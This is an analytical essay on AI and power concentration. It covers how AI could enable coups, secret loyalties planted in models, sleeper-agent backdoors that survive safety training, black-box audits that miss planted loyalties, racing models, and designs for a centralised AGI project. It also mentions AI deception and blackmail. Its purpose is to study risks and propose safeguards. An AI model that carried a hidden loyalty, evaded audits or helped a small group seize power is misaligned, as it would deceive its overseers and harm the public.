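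The comparison with the East India Company works better for what the company did in London. It had no army to use against Parliament there, and it got its way with shares, bribes and friendly candidates. Dalrymple describes a 1693 investigation that found the company guilty of bribery, after which it began backing candidates who favoured its policies. Its spending in Britain came to equal about a quarter of the government's. Members of Parliament had reasons beyond any single bribe to protect it, much as a modern legislature might hesitate to damage companies that support the stock market. The people of Bengal, who suffered most from the company's rule, had no vote in Parliament. People outside the United States are in a somewhat similar position today when American companies and officials decide how AI will work.

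States still have the courts, the police and the power to tax, so they can arguably always win against a company if they want to. The Defense Department, for example, was able to shut out Anthropic, which investors later valued at almost $2 trillion when it listed on the stock market in November 2026. Dalrymple, quoted by the progressive news site Common Dreams, thinks the tools for breaking up corporate power "still exist" but that governments lack the nerve to use them. Money, dependence, persuasion and expertise can all weaken a government's willingness to act without changing its formal powers. Britain always had a stronger army at home than the East India Company and the legal right to end its charter. Yet it took over the company's lands and troops only after the Indian rebellion of 1857, more than ninety years after the company won the right to tax Bengal.

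## How control of AI could be used to seize power

Anyone who takes power by force depends on people who might turn on them. The East India Company conquered much of India with local recruits, but in May 1857 its Indian soldiers mutinied. The mutiny grew into a rebellion in which the company lost control of large parts of the north, and which ended its rule. Several researchers think advanced AI could end this dependence on other people and let a handful of people, or even one person, take over a country.

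The fullest version of the argument is *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI. They have in mind AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computer systems. With such systems, they think, a coup could succeed even in an established democracy. Their reasoning comes down to five premises:

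1. People who seize or hold power have always needed many others to cooperate.
2. Advanced AI could do the work of those others.
3. Whoever builds or commands the AI could make it loyal to a few people.
4. Those few could have AI that nobody else can match.
5. Courts, legislatures and other existing checks would not stop them in time.

### Why rulers need other people

On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Legislators got into the building and voted within hours to lift martial law. One commander later testified that he had been ordered to drag them out and had not done so.

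The more people a plot needs, the more likely it is that someone will refuse to take part or inform on the others. If each participant has an independent 5 percent chance of doing so, the chance that nobody does is less than 1 percent in a plot of 100 people, 36 percent in a plot of 20, and 77 percent in a plot of five. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use their most advanced systems in-house, says that an AI-enabled coup might take very few conspirators, whereas ordinary coups take many.

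The calculation treats each person's choice as independent, but soldiers in real coups watch each other and tend to side with whoever seems to be winning. Davidson and colleagues point out that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out. So the need for cooperation is a weaker check than it sounds, and much of that cooperation consists of doing nothing. This check still seems to matter most where people would least expect to get away with a coup, including in long-established democracies.

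Rulers also need people after they seize power. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei writes that today's autocracies can be only as repressive as the people who carry out their orders will tolerate. Davidson told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the Industrial Revolution helped democracy emerge because a country did better with an educated, free population. If AI does the work, a government loses that economic reason to keep its citizens healthy and free.

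Oil is a partial test of the economic argument, because a government that lives on oil revenue also needs its citizens' labour less. Several Gulf monarchies fit the prediction, but Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has remained one. Losing the economic reason for democracy may therefore do less damage where institutions are already strong, though Norway still needs people to staff its army, courts and oil industry.

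### Replacing soldiers and officials with AI

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 91,000 people in 1989 to watch a population of about 16 million. Much of their work was reading, listening and keeping files, which AI can increasingly do. Amodei thinks a sufficiently powerful system could read the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who never said so outright. He expects such a system to run as millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

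Force is harder to automate than surveillance. An AI model has no body, so somebody still has to arrest people, guard buildings and repair vehicles. Amodei answers that AI could take over existing robots and speed up the design of new ones, and that people already work for employers they have never met. An AI could hire staff this way, but they might still refuse to shoot at a crowd, which is the kind of order the argument is about.

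Armed drones are the more serious candidate to replace soldiers. Amodei's worst case is a swarm of millions or billions of them that could defeat any army and follow every citizen around. He also says that the drones in Ukraine are not yet fully autonomous. People still build, transport, charge and launch them, and a general strike by these workers would ground most of the fleet. Replacing people with AI is therefore much more plausible for spies, analysts and planners than for soldiers, and will probably remain so until robots can maintain other robots. A would-be ruler who already has some loyal troops may not need to wait that long, because AI could make a small force much more effective.

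### Open and secret loyalty

Davidson and colleagues describe two ways in which AI could come to serve a few people. In one, a leader openly replaces staff with AI systems that answer only to that leader. A president might say that a war requires a faster chain of command, and replace officers with AI systems that take orders directly from the president. Generals and legislators might refuse to allow this, but the change could come in small steps, each with a plausible military reason, and few politicians want to be responsible for slowing the army down during a war.

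The other way is a secret loyalty, where the AI seems to serve its users or the public but favours the interests of one person or group. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs*, a short profile that draws largely on the Forethought report, describes such systems spreading through the economy, the government and the army while they look for chances to help the people they secretly serve. Davidson and colleagues worry especially about AI that helps to build later AI, since it could pass the loyalty on to its successors. An army might then buy a secretly loyal system from a developer that had never planned a coup, or one where the employees responsible had left years before.

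Some evidence suggests that hidden behaviour of this general kind is possible. Anthropic's researchers trained "sleeper agents", models that behaved normally until a particular trigger appeared, and found that the triggered behaviour could survive standard safety training. 80,000 Hours takes this as a sign that secret loyalties may be feasible, while noting that the experiment had a different purpose. Responding to a trigger in a fixed way is considerably simpler than working for someone's interests for years, undetected, in situations nobody foresaw.

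A more basic objection is that developers don't control their models well enough to make them loyal to anyone. Amodei calls training "more an art than a science" and lists deception and blackmail among the behaviours that have turned up in AI systems. A dictator who handed his army to such a system would be taking a considerable risk. But many people are working on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what its operators want, and a solution would help a dictator as much as anyone else. *Extreme power concentration*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, starts from the premise that even if alignment succeeds, the people who control AI will need everyone else less and less.

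### Exclusive access

If everyone has equally good AI, anyone plotting to seize power faces opponents whose AI is as good as their own. Amodei argues more generally that better drones, better cyber defence and protection against propaganda might all work, but only for defenders whose AI is comparable to the attacker's.

Nobody seems to have had a large enough lead in 2026 to rule that out, since even open-weight models were only about four months behind. Proponents reply that a lead of a few months could come to mean much more. If AI research sped up tenfold for everyone and the runner-up were still four months behind, the leader would be ahead by what now takes 40 months, roughly the time between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the best models of July 2026.

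Nobody knows whether anything like this will happen. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* says the leading project's power over the rest of the world depends on how fast AI progress becomes, how long it stays that fast, and how far the project can get without outside suppliers. It concludes only that current evidence cannot rule out very fast, very sustained and very concentrated progress. But the economists' estimates of research feedback described earlier put AI well short of the point where progress accelerates by itself, and OpenAI and Anthropic still rent most of their computing power from other companies.

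The small gap between developers also gives limited protection against a coup, because a coup pits people within one country against each other. A Chinese open-weight model four months behind the frontier would do little to help the US Congress resist a president who has the frontier model, most of the chips and the army. Amodei describes a world in which several powers have equally good AI and none can conquer the others, yet each can repress its own population. To prevent that, courts, legislatures and citizens inside each country would need capable AI of their own and enough chips to run it.

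### Whether existing checks would hold

In a podcast interview, Hadshar doubts that checks and balances that "evolved over many centuries to work at human speeds" would still work against very fast AI. In Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, a judge blocked one of the two designations within four weeks, which is quick for a court. In four weeks, AI systems working at ten times human speed, the bottom of Amodei's range, would do the equivalent of 40 weeks of human work.

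Not every step in a coup would go faster, though. Troops would still have to drive to the capital, and a population takes time to accept or reject a new ruler. Governments also have crude powers that don't depend on speed, such as cutting off the electricity to a data centre. These might be enough to stop a company, but they are less useful against a head of government, who would be the one to order their use.

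AI could also strengthen some checks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that better surveillance could help catch a group plotting a coup. But it also notes that regimes struggle to keep their supporters loyal indefinitely, a problem that AI with permanent values might solve. Surveillance protects a constitution only if the people running the surveillance are loyal to the constitution, so it helps far more against rebels and companies than against a president who controls the intelligence services.

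Amodei isn't sure that nuclear weapons would deter a group that wanted to rule more than one country. Powerful AI might find hidden nuclear-armed submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches, and a takeover through surveillance and propaganda might never produce a moment when nuclear retaliation seemed justified. He admits that perhaps none of this is feasible.

Hadshar thinks power could become extremely concentrated without a coup, if a small elite gained AI so capable that elections continued but no longer decided much. This argument is harder to dismiss than one about a coup because it doesn't assume drones or a plot. It is also harder to test, because there would be no clear moment when anyone could say it had happened.

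### Companies, generals and heads of government

Davidson and colleagues consider three groups who might use AI to seize power: leaders of AI companies, military officers and political leaders. A company leader would know the AI best but has no army. An officer commands all or part of an army and would need military AI that obeyed unlawful orders. A president or prime minister has legal authority over the army, the police and, to a large extent, the companies. In a 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson discusses coups by companies separately from coups by heads of government.

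*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* uses "asymmetric advantage" to mean what someone gains by combining AI with something else. A government might combine it with its security services to repress citizens. A developer might sell its AI to everyone and still keep nearly all the economic benefit, which would leave it dominant without violence.

Amodei ranks the possible culprits in order of severity. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first, because China combines strong AI with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies with competitive AI come second, because AI tools need so few operators that a government could get around the safeguards that normally keep its army and spies from turning on the population. Non-democratic countries that host large data centres come third, because their governments could seize the data centres. AI companies come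 fourth, which Amodei finds "somewhat awkward" to say as the head of one.

His case against the companies is that they control large data centres, train the best models, know most about how to use them, and in some cases talk to tens or hundreds of millions of people every day. He writes that they mainly lack "the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state". Much of what an AI autocracy needs would be illegal for a company to build, or at least very suspicious. He thinks a company could still use its products to "brainwash" its users. The persuasion experiments described earlier are only limited support for that worry, since most of the effect of a single conversation had worn off within months. But they didn't test an assistant that someone talks to every day for years.

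It is unusual for a chief executive to put his own industry on such a list, though he puts it last, behind three kinds of government. That ranking suits Anthropic's business in some ways, which doesn't make it wrong. The essay goes on to argue for blocking chip sales to China and for supplying AI to democratic armies and intelligence agencies, as Anthropic does. *AI Behind Closed Doors* puts more weight on companies, warning that they may acquire capabilities once held by states, such as sophisticated intelligence analysis and advanced cyberweapons, without states' democratic checks.

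### The November 2026 estimates

In November 2026, Forethought estimated a chance of about 23 percent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, and about 8 percent that this happens through a route led by the head of a company. Both estimates assume that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human at almost everything) arrives this century and that someone solves alignment.

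Someone who thinks there is a 60 percent chance that both assumptions hold would get an overall figure of about 14 percent (0.6 × 23), of which about 5 points would come from company heads. The figures leave out futures in which alignment fails and the AI itself takes control. They include coups as well as cases in which a few people gain control gradually and legally.

Heads of government account for most of the risk that someone uses AI to seize power, and company heads account for roughly a third. This is largely because a company head would have to build overwhelming power without the state noticing, and then defeat the state. A head of government already commands the army and the police, and mainly needs to stop other people from saying no. Governments can also take what companies have, by law or by force, which companies can't easily do to governments. If a government merged the leading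 developers into a single project, its leader would also gain exclusive access to their AI.

The figures rest on personal judgement. There are no past cases of superintelligence from which to estimate how often a few people would take control, and ordinary coups are a poor guide because they depended on human soldiers. Small changes in judgement can also change the figures a lot. As an illustration, which is not Forethought's method, suppose each of the five premises at the start of this section has a 75 percent chance of holding if the ones before it do. The chance that all five hold is then 0.75⁵, or about 24 percent. At 60 percent each it falls to 8 percent, and at 90 percent it rises to 59 percent. Hardly anyone could give a good reason for choosing 75 percent over 60 or 90.

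People who choose to study a risk full-time also tend to think it is large, and Forethought's staff have worked on this one for years. The expert panel described earlier provides a little outside support. It rated power centralisation among the most severe AI risks, although its members answered a different question about the next five years.

The second digit of the 23 percent means almost nothing, and the figure is best read as a sign that some well-informed people take the danger seriously and wouldn't be astonished if it happened. The split between governments and companies is probably more trustworthy than the total, because an error about how fast AI will advance would tend to raise or lower both parts together. Even the split could be badly wrong if, for example, one developer secretly built a long lead.

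The estimate also doesn't measure how bad such a future would be. Most people who write about it assume it would be terrible. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI*, another LessWrong essay, is guardedly optimistic. It argues that people tend to become better under good circumstances, and that near-perfect power and knowledge are the best circumstances anyone could have. But this is a claim about people in general, and those who seize countries are not a random sample of them. If the optimism were wrong, nobody could correct the mistake.

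### Safeguards

Developers can publish rules about whom a model serves, including a rule that it will not help anyone take power illegally, whether that person is its user, its developer or the president. Such rules would do more to prevent open loyalty to one person or group than secret loyalty. Human soldiers and officials can refuse illegal orders, and replacing them with AI would weaken that check less if the AI refused the orders that people in those jobs ought to refuse. Publishing the rules also lets legislators and rival companies see how a system is supposed to behave before an army depends on it.

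Such a rule looks compatible with the Defense Department's demand for "all lawful uses", since a coup is not lawful. But people disagree about the law when it matters most. Two courts reached opposite results about whether the government could blacklist Anthropic, and a model in a real constitutional crisis might have to choose a side within minutes. Davidson and 80,000 Hours therefore also want military systems to require approval from several independent people for extreme actions, so that no single commander could order one. Amodei, who worries about too few "fingers on the button", suggests that some of this oversight should come from branches of government other than the executive.

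The rules also apply only to models trained to follow them. For internal work, developers often keep "helpful-only" versions that carry out any instruction. 80,000 Hours recommends restricting access to these versions and monitoring how people inside the company use them, which would make it harder for an executive to plan a takeover with the company's own AI.

Outside audits are the main defence against secret loyalties, in which a developer, or a few of its staff, sells the government an AI that secretly works for someone else. But *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that auditors who could test a model only from the outside usually missed a planted loyalty, and that monitoring the training data was much more reliable. Auditors would therefore need the developer's consent, or a legal power, to access its training process. Davidson and colleagues also want governments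 to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that if one supplier's model had a secret loyalty, it would control only part of the system.

To counter exclusive access, Hadshar wants several branches of government to have advanced AI, so that a legislature or a court could analyse the executive's actions as quickly as the executive takes them. This would help most against a gradual takeover, in which a president's staff outthinks everyone meant to supervise it. It would help less once soldiers were in the streets, because analysis alone wouldn't stop them. 80,000 Hours cautions that spreading powerful AI widely brings its own risks, but giving it to a few public institutions is a much more limited step than publishing it for everyone.

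Amodei adds that companies could publicly promise not to build or stockpile military hardware in private, not to let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability, and not to use their products as propaganda for themselves. He thinks ordinary corporate governance is unlikely to be enough, because it exists to protect shareholders, who might gain a lot if their company seized power. A promise alone would not restrain someone already planning a coup, but breaking it would give employees and officials a clear warning.

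That warning is useful only if someone can pass it on safely. Legal protection for whistleblowers would let an engineer who found a hidden loyalty, or saw an executive using the company's AI to plan against the government, report it without being ruined. It would work against any plot that still needed human help, and it might deter people from starting one. Employees can also influence senior executives, as when objections from OpenAI's employees led Brockman to withhold his second donation to Leading the Future. But their influence depends on the company needing them. As AI takes over more of the research, fewer people will be in a position to notice that something is wrong, and if only five people are involved in a plot, there may be nobody else who knows enough to report it.

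## Whether fewer developers would mean less racing and fewer accidents

Having many developers looks safer than having few if very capable AI could help a few people take over a country, but it also creates other dangers. Developers may rush to beat each other, any one of them may cause an accident, and each keeps models that someone could steal. These dangers would exist even if every developer meant well, so the case for having fewer developers doesn't depend on finding a good one.

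### Racing to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

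A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, because the AI works with probability *s* and the team prefers its own success to the rival's by *e*. The gain is therefore ε × *s* × *e*/µ. The cost is ε/*n*, the added chance of a disaster in cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

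*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if that comes to more than 1.

With µ and *e* both equal to 1, the risk of disaster is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. Extra teams raise the risk because they make each team less likely to win. A team's skipped precautions are then less likely to matter, but skipping them improves its chances as much as before.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Putting numbers into their formulas gives these risks of disaster:

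| µ | Enmity | Teams | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

In every row of the table, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor anyone else's. A team that knows it is weak has to take more risk to win. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, so a leader that is barely ahead drops nearly all of them. Real developers fall somewhere between ignorance and full information, since public rankings show small gaps but nobody outside a company sees its internal models. Armstrong and colleagues don't simply recommend secrecy, because it makes it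 harder for teams to trust each other and reach agreements.

More teams can even reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability and capability matters far more to winning than skimping on safety does. With µ = 10 and *e* = 1, the risk is 1.3 percent for two teams and 0.5 percent for five. The risk falls because only weak teams skimp on safety, and the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

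These results depend on several assumptions. The model assumes that precautions always slow a team down, but real customers might prefer a safer product. The number of teams may also matter only above a threshold. With µ = 4, *e* = 1 and no information, up to four teams take every precaution, and adding a fifth raises the risk to 20 percent. Nobody knows what µ is for real AI research. The model also assumes that there is one winner and that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so an extra team adds risk only by making the others less careful.

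*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes how competing companies could cut their safety spending until winning is barely worthwhile. People seem to respond to rivals in roughly this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Fear of falling behind and the opponent's behaviour pushed them towards unsafe choices, and their taste for risk alone didn't explain this. Every race had two players, so the experiment can't show whether a third or fourth would have led to more unsafe choices.

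Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, approaches the question as an economist. In his model, developers choose how much of their compute to spend on capability research. Faster research improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize, but it also raises the risk of a catastrophe that wipes out every developer's stake. A developer accepts a month's delay only if the delay reduces the danger by enough, and Gan calls that minimum the hurdle. For *N* developers it is

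*N* × *r* + κ × (*N* − 1) × π.

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of the industry's value, and κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning. The first term grows with *N* because each developer counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The second grows because there are more rivals to take the prize from. In Gan's example, two developers face a hurdle of 5.0 percent a month and a 53 percent risk of catastrophe. With three developers the figures are 8.3 and 75 percent, and with four they are 10.6 and 81 percent.

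The 75 percent is an assumption that Gan borrowed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also fitted κ so that three developers would race as fast as that scenario requires. The example is therefore much better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

The hurdle falls to *r* alone if there is only one developer, but also if several developers follow a binding rule that sets the same research share for all. In Gan's example, such a rule cuts the risk with three developers from 75 percent to 6 percent. A binding agreement could therefore, in principle, stop the racing as effectively as a merger would, without putting all the most capable AI in one organisation.

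### The number of chances for a catastrophe

Even without a race, more projects may mean more accidents. If each project has an independent 5 percent risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of *n* projects causes one is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 18.5 percent for four projects and 40.1 percent for ten.

The total risk is lower if the projects share some of it. Suppose a technique they all rely on has a 2.5 percent chance of failing for all of them at once, and each project has enough separate risk to bring its own total to 5 percent.

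| How the risks are related | 1 project | 4 projects | 10 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5% | 18.5% | 40.1% |
| About half shared | 5% | 12.1% | 24.8% |
| Entirely shared | 5% | 5% | 5% |

In practice, developers probably share some risks but not others. They hire from the same pool of researchers and train their models in similar ways, so a flaw in a common method could affect all of them, while a badly configured test or a careless manager would affect one company.

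The calculation also treats each project's danger as fixed. If four projects merged and the merged project ran four times as many risky experiments, the risk might hardly change. Gan tried both possibilities. In his main version, adding developers doesn't change the total danger at a given speed of research, so all the extra risk comes from racing. In another version, each new developer adds a fixed amount of danger. Developers then sometimes race less as their number grows, but the total risk still rose with each developer added, from one to five.

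### When the most optimistic developer decides

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a situation in which several people can each take a step that would affect everyone. If each acts on their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best, because one person who underestimates the harm is enough. This can happen without accidents or rivalry, even when everyone involved wants only the common good. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winner may have overpaid, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

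Suppose each developer has a model that is too dangerous to release, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding that its model is safe. The chance of at least one release is 10 percent with one developer and 41 percent with five (1 − 0.9⁵).

Going from five developers to one therefore helps a good deal. But if the five voted and released the model only when a majority agreed, the chance of a mistaken release would be under 1 percent, much lower than with a single developer. The advantage would shrink if they tended to make the same mistakes. Still, the unilateralist's curse is a stronger argument for deciding jointly than for having fewer developers. Bostrom and colleagues propose something close to joint decision-making, a "principle of conformity" that discourages people from acting alone, and they consider three ways of putting it into practice.

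Conformity would prevent good actions as well as bad ones. Whistleblowers, for example, usually act against the wishes of the people around them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle of conformity.

### Protecting models from theft

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Fewer developers would mean fewer sets of weights to protect, and one large project could afford better security than several small ones.

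Security at AI companies was weak in 2024. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) uses a scale from the research organisation RAND that runs from SL1 to SL5. He says that no company had reached SL3, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and that stopping a determined state requires SL4 or SL5. Government facilities with that level of security may ban personal phones, put staff in windowless rooms and question them about their finances, sex lives and drug use. Belfield expects such rules to slow research and drive people away, so no company is likely to adopt them unless its rivals must do the same.

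A government could impose such rules on five projects as well as on one. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, which also published the coup report, argues that several projects could probably be secure enough if the US government helped them or set strict standards. It also warns that a single project would attract more serious attacks, possibly before its defences were ready. Some of a project's exposure to attack depends on how many employees and buildings it has, so a very large project could be harder to protect than the smaller ones it replaced.

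The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is a discouraging precedent. It was a single secret project with wartime security, but the Soviet Union had several spies inside it, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs.

Forethought thinks a merger would do more to stop ordinary thieves from stealing AI models than to stop China, which has the resources for a serious attack and would have a stronger reason to attempt one. For now, a state may gain less from stealing a model than one might expect, because open-weight models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. Theft would matter much more if that gap widened.

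### The debate over a single Western project

Forethought's note considers an extreme case in which the US government merges all Western work on AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at essentially all intellectual tasks) or shuts down every project but the leading one. Forethought expects this to reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps not by much, because teams inside the project might still compete and regulation could restrain racing even if the companies stayed separate. Some competition is useful, because rivals inspect each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

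Merging American AI projects could either ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling chips might give the US a bigger lead, which would let it slow down later, when the systems became dangerous. But bureaucracy could erode that lead, and China might merge its own projects in response or try to hold up American progress, for example by blockading Taiwan. If the US had merged its projects to beat China, its politicians might also find it hard to pause, even with time to spare.

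Forethought is more confident that power would become more concentrated. No Western competitor would have the expertise and the motive to expose any wrongdoing by the project, which would also have less reason to sell its best AI to anyone else. The project would be closer to the government than several companies could be, if only because there is one president to deal with. Rules could require it to share access and accept oversight, but Forethought points out that these would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", so a project that became powerful enough could abandon them.

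It concludes that nobody should be confident either way, but that a single project would "probably" do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. It also argues that a single project isn't inevitable. Rising costs might leave room for two or three developers, and a government can control companies through contracts without merging them. If one company started to pull far ahead, a law could make it sell access cheaply, or sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one.

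That conclusion depends heavily on how likely AI is to escape human control. Forethought's note puts the risk of disaster from AI with the wrong goals below 10 percent, which is lower than many people in the field put it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a single project would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a fifth but add 4 percentage points to the risk of a dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the takeover risk starts at 10 percent, the project cuts it by only 2 points and does more harm than good, but if it starts at 50 percent, the cut is 10 points and the project does more good than harm. One reader made much the same objection in reply to the note, adding that human dictators are a worry only if humans are still in charge.

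Another reader thought the note had missed an argument about the number of attempts. On this view, each attempt to build AGI could produce a dangerous system, and one such system is enough to cause disaster. But if well-behaved AI systems could contain a dangerous one, extra projects would add defenses as well as risks.

Readers also disagreed about whether a single project would be fast. One thought centralisation would slow progress enormously and considered this the most important point in its favour. Others pointed to the Manhattan Project, which was quick, though hardly anyone had been working on a bomb before it. Research on nuclear fusion slowed after it became centralised, but that may be because the necessary magnets and materials didn't exist yet. A related criticism was that Forethought compared one project with several at the same date. The danger depends more on how capable the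 AI is than on the date, so it would be fairer to compare one project that reaches a given capability early with several that reach it later.

In another reply, a reader doubted that several projects could be as secure as one, since a thief can target the least secure. Another reader dropped a similar argument they had been drafting after considering whom the current US administration might put in charge. This concern about who would be in charge seems stronger than any general argument about centralisation, because a merger can't easily be undone after the wrong person takes over. The replies also included a compromise, credited to the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in which one coalition would develop several AGIs side by side so that no single system or site had all the power.

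### Designs for a public project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how the US government could run a single AGI project with less risk. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether it should. Her proposals draw on interviews with experts and on the rules for nuclear plants, factories and aircraft.

The central safeguard is a board of civilian technical experts, with powers set by Congress. The project would have to present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe, before training a model, after the main stage of training, before using the model internally, and before giving it new permissions. The board would have to approve each step by more than a simple majority. Appointments could follow the example of the board that oversees US nuclear weapons facilities, which has up to five Senate-confirmed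 members, no more than three of them from the same party.

Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, much as a Toyota factory worker can stop the production line. They might have to justify the halt within an hour, and extending it would need approval from increasingly senior people. Staff could dissent anonymously through a representative. Internal auditors would check that the project followed its own rules, and a separate team would estimate the risk at each step without having to decide whether to proceed. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants a plan for a coup by people inside the project, which might mean shutting it down or sending in the army.

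These measures are better suited to preventing accidents than abuse. The board would decide whether a model was safe to train, not what the government could use it for, and Hastings-Woodhouse says her proposal doesn't cover the wider danger of concentrated power. Sending in the army also wouldn't help against a president who was behind the coup. This gap is serious because heads of government account for most of the risk in Forethought's estimates of AI-enabled takeovers.

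Belfield's alternative is a partnership between the US, allied democracies and private companies. He ranks it against projects run by companies or by one government, with 1 as the best:

| Property | Companies | One government | US and allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unlikely to cause harmful racing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
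| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The rankings are his own judgement, and they can't simply be added up, because an allied project that never happens has none of the other advantages.

Belfield expects the US government to make most of the decisions. Its partners would have "voice", because the US would consult them, and "exit", because they could leave and withdraw their money and supplies. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are important to making AI chips, so this gives them real influence. A plan to use the AI against another country or against Americans would also be harder to keep secret with several governments and companies involved. But Belfield admits that the East Asian allies depend on the US for defence, which makes their threat to leave less believable.

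The partnership would begin with one pilot model and grow in stages. It could later absorb private projects without any ban on private training, by getting priority or even exclusive access to the newest chips. Licensed companies in each member country could adapt the finished models and sell access to them, while inspectors watched for copying and dangerous changes. This would limit the partnership's control over how people use AI, but it could still leave one organisation training frontier models instead of about four.

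Belfield argued in part that the largest computing clusters might become too expensive for companies. That argument looks weaker now that five companies are on course to spend $770 billion in a single year. He also compares the partnership to the American-led F-35 fighter programme, whose cost allies shared, and notes that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

Forethought's note and the replies to it both describe a narrower design, in which the central project would do only the safety tests and the first, most expensive stage of training, and several companies would turn its models into products. This would take away the project's commercial power, but the project would still have the best model before anyone else, the advantage that matters most to someone planning a coup.

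### Objections to relying on one project

If a single project missed a dangerous flaw or a secret loyalty in a model, the problem could reach every company and government department that used the model. Nobody could protect themselves by buying from several suppliers, as Davidson and colleagues recommend for critical systems, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to find the problem. The auditors and dissent channels Hastings-Woodhouse describes would help, but they would belong to the organisation they were supposed to check.

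A single project might also try fewer approaches to safety. If four developers each tried a different method, and each method had an independent 50 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 94 percent, compared with 50 percent for a single method. Hastings-Woodhouse would give each line of safety research its own team within the project. That could work, though people who share a budget and a director often end up agreeing. One reader of Forethought's note thought this had happened in fusion research, where supporters of one reactor design won most of the government money for half a century.

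Variety also raises the chance that at least one developer will have an accident, because developers that use different methods are less likely to fail together. Variety is therefore most useful if developers can test their methods and copy the best one before their models are dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. After that point, each new method adds to the risk.

The other main objection is that a rival state would speed up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, if four Western developers and one Chinese developer are racing, with µ at 1, enmity at 0.5 and everyone's capability public, the risk of disaster is 67 percent. Merging the four Western developers leaves two teams and lowers the risk to 42 percent. But if the merger turns a commercial race into a contest between states, and enmity rises to 1, the risk goes back up to 67 percent.

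Governments can also race against a threat they have misjudged. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed their haste on mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress. She would therefore keep the people who track China's progress separate from the people building the AI, who might exaggerate China's progress to justify going faster. She also wants a project to develop ways of checking that countries are keeping to an agreement, so that they can still slow down together.

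Belfield hopes an allied project would frighten China less than a purely American one, because it would be harder to use for a surprise attack. The partners could also share some risk assessments with China without giving away how the models work. China would still have to believe that there was no second, secret project. Belfield thinks the absence of one would become easier to show as costs rose, since no member could easily hide another project of the same size.

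## Whether a leading developer's lead pays for safety

One defence of concentration is that a leading company that takes safety seriously has room to slow down when its systems become dangerous and can set an example for its rivals. On this view, those benefits make the power that comes with being first worth accepting, and they don't require a merger or a government project. Anthropic has argued along these lines since its founders left OpenAI in 2021.

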